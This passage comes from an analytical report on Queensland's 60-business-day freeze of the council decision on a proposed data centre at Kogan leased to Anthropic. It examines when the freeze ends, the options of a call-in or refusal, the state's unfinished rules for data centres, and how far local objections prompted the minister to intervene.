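But these grounds don't show whether Bleijie favours the project, because a minister can use them either to speed up a decision or to delay one. The minister largely judges for himself whether a state interest exists. In March 2025, Bleijie also relied on an economic or environmental interest when he ordered a quick decision on one of the wind farms.

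The reference to electricity and water is more informative because these were two of the objectors' main concerns. Roads, noise and housing might count as social effects, but AAP does not report that the direction named them.

The council cannot decide the application during the freeze, but it can probably keep working on it. Its staff could read the submissions, ask the developer where the construction water would come from, and draft conditions for a possible approval. Bleijie said the state would continue to work with the council on the assessment. How much the council can do is somewhat uncertain, because the government lists the wind farm order as one that "suspends the assessment", even though the order itself only barred a decision.

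### How a refusal or a call-in would differ

The council could still approve the application after the freeze, whereas a refusal would end it unless the developer won an appeal.

Howland reports that the state is considering a call-in, which would make Bleijie the decision-maker. He would first have to give notice of the proposed call-in and let people respond.

Objectors could appeal to the Planning and Environment Court if the council approved the project, but not against the merits of a minister's decision on a called-in application. A call-in would also remove the developer's right to a merits appeal, which would matter to it only if Bleijie refused the project or imposed conditions it disliked. A court could still review whether the minister had made a serious legal error, but not whether the data centre should go ahead.

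Bleijie must also explain the freeze to parliament by tabling a report, within 14 sitting days, on the nature of the direction and the matters he considered. The Queensland Government's *Report to the Legislative Assembly* on the January 2025 order describes this duty. Bleijie's report should be the best evidence of why he acted, but the freeze could end before it is due because parliament usually sits for only a few days in a sitting week and takes a long summer break.

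### When the freeze ends

The order lasts 60 business days, as Howland and Constantin reported, which is about three months or a little longer. AAP called it a "60-day freeze" and a "two-month stay", which understates its length.

Queensland law generally counts a weekday as a business day unless it is a public holiday. Bleijie issued the direction on a Friday, so the first business day was Monday 30 November. Four public holidays then fall on weekdays: Christmas Day, the Monday replacing Boxing Day, New Year's Day and Australia Day. On that count, the sixtieth business day is 25 February 2027.

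The summer break could extend the freeze. Queensland's planning system pauses some time limits around Christmas, and whether the pause applies to the freeze depends on how the Planning Act defines a business day. If the definition excludes 20 December to 5 January, another nine weekdays do not count and the freeze lasts until 10 March.

| Method of counting | Last day of the freeze |
|---|---|
| 60 calendar days | 26 January 2027 |
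| 60 business days, excluding weekends and public holidays | 25 February 2027 |
| 60 business days, also excluding 20 December to 5 January | 10 March 2027 |

The freeze should end between 25 February and 10 March, unless Bleijie changes it. The first row is wrong, though a reader would conclude it from "60 days".

The council does not have to decide as soon as the freeze ends. Bleijie could also act sooner, as he did with one of the wind farms.

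### The state's unfinished rules for data centres

Constantin reports that the freeze gives Queensland time to finish a planning framework for judging how data centres affect electricity, water and local communities. Queensland is also finalising rules that would move approvals from regional councils to the state and require developers to show they have community support.

Parts of this policy were public before Anthropic signed its lease. On 25 August, The New Daily reported that Queensland was developing its own approach that would require developers to provide a social impact assessment and sign agreements with local councils.

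The next day, parliament passed the law that keeps data centres out of the state's fast track for strategic projects. Allens reports that the exclusion covers centres run for research and development as well as commercial ones. The Queensland Government listed the exclusion among changes meant to "ensure certainty for local communities".

Bleijie also spoke about data centres in parliament that afternoon. According to the Queensland Parliament's *Record of Proceedings* (2026), he said the state's policy would be based on its mix of coal, pumped hydro and renewable energy, and on "listening to regional communities". He spent most of his remarks on the subject attacking the federal energy minister, whom he called "Bowen the bully". He did not say how the government would consult those communities or what it would do if they objected.

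| Measure | First reported | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from the fast track | August 2026 | Passed by parliament |
| Social impact assessments and council agreements | August 2026 | In development |
| Framework for effects on power, water and communities | By 30 November 2026 | Unfinished |
| State approval and proof of community support | By 30 November 2026 | Being finalised |

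Constantin does not say when the new rules take effect or how a developer would prove community support. A poll of residents would be a demanding test for Zerra DC, but a signed agreement with the council could be much easier to get because the mayor has already welcomed the project's benefits.

The agreement is more likely, because Queensland already requires one from wind and solar developers. If the data centre rules work the same way, a developer could meet the "community support" requirement even though most people who wrote to the council were opposed.

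The state could probably introduce such rules quickly, because ministers may be able to add data centres through a regulation, without passing another major planning law. According to the Queensland Government's *Community benefit system overview factsheet*, ministers changed the Planning Regulation to require public assessment of solar farms and make a state agency the decision-maker. The regulation can also specify which kinds of development need a social impact assessment. In December 2025, the Queensland Government (2025) announced similar changes for large batteries.

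Moving approvals to a state agency would differ from a call-in. If the agency used impact assessment, as it does for solar farms, the public could still make submissions and appeal. Councils would no longer make the final decision, but they would gain some bargaining power if developers had to sign agreements with them first.

### Whether the new rules would cover Kogan

If the state follows its precedents for solar farms and batteries, the new rules could force Zerra DC to start again. When the solar farm rules began on 18 July 2025, the state treated most existing applications as not properly made, according to the Queensland Government's *Renewable energy*. Developers had to lodge them again under the new system. The battery rules also required developers with existing applications over 50 MW to complete a social impact assessment and an agreement before they could apply to the state agency.

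A new application for Kogan would probably need a new period of public notification. People who had already objected would then have to write again to protect their right of appeal.

The solar rules made an exception for any application "already subject to a call-in or direction notice under the Planning Act". The freeze appears to be such a notice. If the government copied the exception into its data centre rules, the Kogan application could be exempt from the requirements that the freeze is giving the state time to finish.

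Bleijie may not intend this. The government could easily write the exception differently, or he could call in the application and apply the new standards himself. But the clause could matter more to Kogan than the main requirements, so objectors have reason to look for it as soon as the government publishes a draft.

New federal rules may arrive at about the same time, as the federal government plans to legislate national data centre standards in early 2027. W.Media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* reports that the standards should complement state planning decisions rather than duplicate them, so they would not replace the decision on whether to allow a data centre at Kogan.

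### Why everyone welcomed the freeze

In his statement on the freeze, Bleijie said Queensland was "open for business". He wanted the investment and jobs from data centres, but he wanted the centres to stay out of "people's backyards" and to "help lower power prices and protect our water and data sovereignty". Data sovereignty usually means keeping data under a country's own control and laws.

If these are the standards for the project, lower power prices will be the hardest to meet. The site is in an area for heavy industry and well away from Dalby, and the finished buildings would use little water. But a load this large would tend to raise prices unless it also brought enough new electricity supply. Data sovereignty is an odd issue for a planning decision, since it depends more on what Anthropic runs in the building and which laws apply to the data than on where the building is.

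Smith backed the freeze on 1 December, saying residents deserved confidence "that the right questions have been asked" before anyone made a decision. He was more cautious than in September, when he spoke of "massive" benefits, though he had also said then that the project still needed approval. Supporting the freeze was easy for him because the council had to obey it anyway and it put some of the responsibility on the state. AAP does not report what he thinks of the proposal to take future approvals away from councils.

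The group Western Downs Says Pause had asked for a pause and welcomed the freeze. Its spokesperson, Angela Prenzler, called on the state to listen to local people and complained again about the lack of specific laws. The freeze does not create those laws by itself, so the group will get what it wants only if the state finishes good rules and applies them to this project.

Zerra DC and Anthropic also welcomed the decision, according to AAP. In a joint statement, they called the Western Downs one of the best places in Australia to build AI infrastructure and said they were confident of continuing to work with the state and the council. Constantin's account mentions their confidence but not that they welcomed the delay.

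The companies had little to gain from criticising a minister who may soon decide the application. They might prefer a call-in to a council decision, because any of hundreds of objectors could appeal against a council approval, and an approval from Bleijie would remove most of that risk. The companies have not said that this is why they support the freeze, but it is a good reason not to treat their support as a concession to the objectors.

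## How far the opposition caused the freeze

The opposition probably affected when the Queensland government stepped in. It had much less influence on the state's decision to write rules for data centres, because the state made that decision before nearly all the objections. The final decision is still pending, so the opposition's effect on it is unknown.

In the statements AAP and Constantin quote, the planning minister, Jarrod Bleijie, never says that the objections made him act. AAP writes in a photo caption that community concern "has prompted the review". This may be true, but AAP quotes nobody in the government saying so.

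### What changed between September and November

When the government celebrated Anthropic's lease in mid-September, it already knew how large the project was and that the state's own data centre rules were unfinished. Neither the project's size nor the unfinished rules can by itself explain why the state stopped the council in November but not in September.

By late November, 593 more submissions had arrived and the application was much closer to a decision. Public notification had closed, Zerra DC's consultants had filed their summary of the submissions, and the federal regulator had finished with the project. On 26 November Sean described the council's decision as the next step. Bleijie issued his order the following day.

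Two days is little time to prepare a formal direction, so his officials had probably started work before the federal finding of 25 November. The finding is unlikely to have given them the idea, but it may have hurried them by removing one reason for the council to wait.

The effect of the objections is harder to separate from that of the approaching decision, because public notification led to both. An order not to decide is useful only when a decision is near, so a minister who did not care about the objections might also have waited until late November to issue one.

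The premier and the mayor both liked the project, so if only a handful of people had objected, the state government could easily have let the council decide and taken some of the credit for the jobs. That was much riskier after 595 hostile or cautious submissions, and after Reuters reported a week before the freeze that residents overwhelmingly opposed the project.

The order also stopped the council from refusing the project. The mayor was enthusiastic, but the other councillors might not have voted for it, and they face an election in 2028. If the state government wanted the investment, it may have worried that they would side with the objectors. In that case, the opposition would have helped cause the freeze by giving the state a reason to protect the project.

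### Whether the official reasons came from the objectors

Bleijie's direction and the objectors' concerns both covered electricity and water. This overlap is weaker evidence of the objectors' influence than it looks, because almost anyone assessing a huge data centre would start with those subjects. Toowoomba's councillors were already trying to protect their drinking water in August, and the federal government was already planning national standards for both electricity and water.

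AAP's account of the direction refers to social impacts only in general terms. If the direction had mentioned concerns more specific to Kogan, such as noise at nearby homes, damage to Dalby-Kogan Road or rents in Dalby, the submissions would be a likely source.

Bleijie also said he wanted to protect "data sovereignty", a phrase from an older argument. The premier was using it in August to defend Queensland's approach to powering data centres. At the time, Michael Berkman, a Greens member of the state parliament, called it a "buzzword" and said the premier did not know what it meant (Berkman, 2026, *Speech on AI data centres*).

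Bleijie's promise to keep data centres out of "people's backyards" sounds like a response to public anger, but it fits the disputes in Sydney and Melbourne better than a 725-hectare site beside power stations. He may have been thinking about opposition to data centres in general as much as the submissions about this project.

### What members of parliament said

The site's state member could be either Ann Leahy or Bryson Head, both of the Liberal National Party (LNP), which governs Queensland. Kogan lies between Dalby, which is in Leahy's seat of Warrego, and Chinchilla, which is in Head's neighbouring seat of Callide. Both won their seats at the 2024 election. The federal seat is Maranoa, which David Littleproud of the National Party won in 2025.

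None of the three appears in AAP's or Constantin's report on the freeze, and there is no public evidence that any of them pressed Bleijie for it. Leahy was well placed to do so privately, because she joined the cabinet after the 2024 election as minister for local government and water, and the dispute involves both. But her position could equally have made her reluctant to criticise a project the premier had welcomed.

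The clearest opposition in parliament came from the Greens, and it began before the Anthropic deal. Elizabeth Watson-Brown, a federal member from Brisbane, called for safeguards and "proper regulation of this industry" in a June speech about data centres across Australia. She warned that without safeguards, data centres would raise retail power prices (Watson-Brown, 2026).

Berkman went further in August, telling the Queensland parliament that "we do not want the data centre boom". He accused both major parties of supporting the boom and suggested, in what he called his "conspiracy theory", that they were fighting over renewable energy to distract people from how unpopular data centres were.

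The LNP and the federal Labor government have real disagreements about coal, which is a simpler explanation for that fight. But Berkman was right that both wanted more data centres. His speech also shows that the government had been warned about public hostility three weeks before the premier announced the lease. The warning evidently did not deter the premier.

The Greens probably did not force the freeze. The LNP has a majority in parliament without them, and Berkman represents an inner-Brisbane seat. Anger among the LNP's own rural voters would worry the government more, especially if it helped a right-wing rival such as One Nation. But the next state election is not due until October 2028, so the government had no urgent electoral reason to act.

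Some of the pressure was against a freeze. In October, the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, argued that developers already engaged well with local communities. The Queenslander's *Don’t scare off data centre investment* (2026) reported the council's comments amid what the article called a growing backlash. Dan Tehan, a federal opposition politician, had supported Queensland's freedom to choose how to power data centres and did not ask the state to slow them down.

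### Other reasons for the state to act

The project's size alone could justify state intervention. Australia's data centre capacity is forecast to grow from about 1.6 GW now to 3.9 GW in 2030, according to Reuters figures cited by Constantin. The full Kogan campus would provide more than 60% of that increase. Few state governments would want to leave a decision about a project this large to a rural council, even if nobody had complained.

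The unfinished rules gave Bleijie another reason for the freeze, because the project might have escaped requirements that the state was about to introduce if the council had approved it in December. He had told parliament in August that the government was developing "the right settings" for data centres, so in November he was partly following through on a policy he had already announced.

Queensland also had reason to finish its own rules before the federal legislation planned for early 2027. Gadens' *Data centre planning approvals in Queensland* notes that the federal government has reserved the right to override state approaches that conflict with its energy requirements. Queensland could better defend a system that was already working. This would help explain a freeze of about three months, but not why the state let the application go through public notification first.

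The freeze may also suit Zerra DC and Anthropic, because it gives Bleijie time to prepare a call-in, which would protect an approval from a merits appeal by objectors. Such an appeal could easily delay the project for longer than the freeze. Gadens says the legal risk to developers is greatest where opposition is organised.

There is no evidence that the companies asked for the freeze. If the state wanted to take over because the objections had made an appeal likely, the opposition would still be a cause of the freeze, even though the freeze helped the developer.

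### What Bleijie did with wind farms

Bleijie's handling of wind farms in 2025 is the best available guide to how he responds to rural opposition. In *Moratorium on renewable energy developments*, a petition signed by 8,850 Queensland residents, Emms (2024) objected to about 4,000 planned wind turbines and the clearing of wildlife habitat for roads. The petition closed on 18 December 2024, and Bleijie paused three wind farm applications within about six weeks, in January 2025.

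The petitioners did not get their moratorium. Bleijie replied to them on 17 March 2025, the same month that he let the Bungaban wind farm proceed to a decision by the state's assessment agency, which approved it. A pause can therefore follow public pressure without giving the protesters what they want.

By contrast, Bleijie refused the Moonlight Range wind farm near Rockhampton in May 2025. The state agency had approved it in December 2024, but he called in the project in April. He gave particular weight to local people's views, saying that nearly nine in ten local submissions had wanted a fresh assessment.

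The Kogan submissions would easily pass a similar test, since nearly all of those from within 200 kilometres opposed the project or asked for a delay. But the minister can decide who counts as local, and a much smaller radius might give a different result. A call-in would also bring a new round of comments, and supporters would have more reason to take part in it.

The comparison with Moonlight Range is less reliable because the politics differ. The LNP was already sceptical of large wind farms, so the Moonlight Range submissions supported a decision that suited it. The government wants the Kogan project, so the same minister might give similar evidence from objectors there much less weight.

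When Bleijie paused wind farms, he was slowing an industry his party disliked. He had no such reason to delay Anthropic's data centre, which makes it more likely that the objections played some part in the freeze.

### The model for the new rules

On 1 May 2025, while he was considering Moonlight Range, Bleijie announced that renewable energy developers would need a binding community benefit agreement with the local council before lodging an application. PV Tech reported that the state would also become the decision-maker for solar farms. The rules began in July, and the government later extended them to large batteries.

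The Queensland Department of State Development, Infrastructure and Planning's *Community Benefit Agreements Guidance* (2025) says developers must identify and address a project's social impacts before its formal assessment begins. At Kogan, by contrast, Zerra DC offered to expand its community engagement after members of the public had made their submissions.

Bleijie has said that this system is a model for data centres. When parliament barred data centres from the fast track for strategic projects in August 2026, he said the government was developing planning rules for them "like we did with other renewable energy projects", according to Allens. Gadens' *Queensland passes landmark critical minerals and state strategic projects legislation* adds that the same amendment also excluded the renewable projects that need a social impact assessment.

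This is strong evidence that the Kogan submissions did not start the rule-making. The council had received the application only ten days earlier, and the project drew just five objections in the month before it named Anthropic. The petition also began in August, very late to influence a law that parliament passed on the 26th.

Opponents of wind farms probably did more to shape the data centre rules than the people who wrote about Kogan, because disputes over wind farms led to the system that the government is now adapting. Opposition to data centres elsewhere may also have contributed.

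Allens reports that another part of the same law, an amendment protecting farmland, was made in response to "numerous public submissions". It says data centres were excluded because the planning rules were not ready. Since the government was evidently willing to credit the public for one change, the lack of any such credit in Allens' account of the exclusion is stronger evidence that public opposition did not cause it.

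The wind farm system would only partly meet the objectors' concerns. An agreement with the council could pay for housing, roads and training, but it could not stop the campus from raising power prices in Brisbane. The battery rules may be a better guide to dealing with prices. Energy-Storage.news' *Queensland government says it, not councils, will decide on battery storage projects* describes statewide standards that each project must meet. Similar standards for data centres could limit water use and require new electricity supply.

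### What happened to other data centres

Several other Australian data centres ran into trouble in 2026, and in the best-known cases it was the company that gave way.

| Project | What happened | Who acted | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman, Sydney | Cancelled in September | The company | Public backlash |
| NextDC, Melbourne | Delayed | The company | Residents' concerns about energy use |
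| GreenSquare, Perth | Withdrawn | The company | Unclear |
| Western Downs Digital Park | Decision frozen in November | The state government | Further assessment of the project's impacts |

The Goodman cancellation is the opponents' clearest success, and both Reuters and Constantin link it to local opposition. But companies cancel projects for several reasons at once, and a backlash is more likely to stop a project that already has problems with power, cost or customers.

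NextDC gave up less, because it delayed its project rather than cancelling it. Reuters reports that the delay set off a sell-off in the company's shares. The sell-off is good evidence that the delay was costly, and it gives other listed developers a reason to take residents seriously before announcing an opening date.

GreenSquare's withdrawal is the weakest evidence of public influence among the three cases. A developer may withdraw an application because it wants to redesign the project, has found a better site or cannot get enough electricity. Without a clear explanation from the company, the withdrawal shows only that another project stopped.

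The objectors at Kogan have so far won less than Goodman's opponents did. Zerra DC and Anthropic have not withdrawn, reduced or voluntarily delayed any part of the project. They can wait more easily because they have a farmland site well away from the suburbs, a willing landowner and a state government that wants their investment.

The other cases may still have influenced Bleijie. By November he had seen public opposition disrupt projects in Sydney and Melbourne, and could reasonably have expected the same in Queensland. According to W.Media, Toowoomba's deputy mayor, Rebecca Vonhoff, sits on the policy executive of the state's local government association, so the government had ways to learn about regional concerns besides the Kogan submissions.

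### Timing, rules and the final decision

The case for the opposition's influence is strongest on timing. Without the submissions, Bleijie might still have stopped the council, because the project was huge and the rules were unfinished. But he would have had less reason to interrupt a friendly council so soon after the premier had welcomed the deal. The objections more likely than not brought the intervention forward or made it firmer. The case would be much stronger if his report to parliament cited the submissions, or if government emails showed that officials began drafting the order after reading them.

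The objectors have probably had little influence on the rules so far, because the government had chosen its general approach by August. The objectors could still affect the details, such as how a developer must prove community support, what it must do about power prices and whether the rules apply to projects already under assessment. The freeze gives them time to argue these points, and the number of submissions makes their views harder to ignore.

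There is no good evidence yet that the opposition has made a refusal more likely. Bleijie has used the same powers to stop one wind farm and to let another go ahead, and he is friendlier to data centres than to either wind farm. The objections may have a larger effect on the conditions of an approval, because the state could demand new electricity supply or firm limits on water use and still get the investment it wants.
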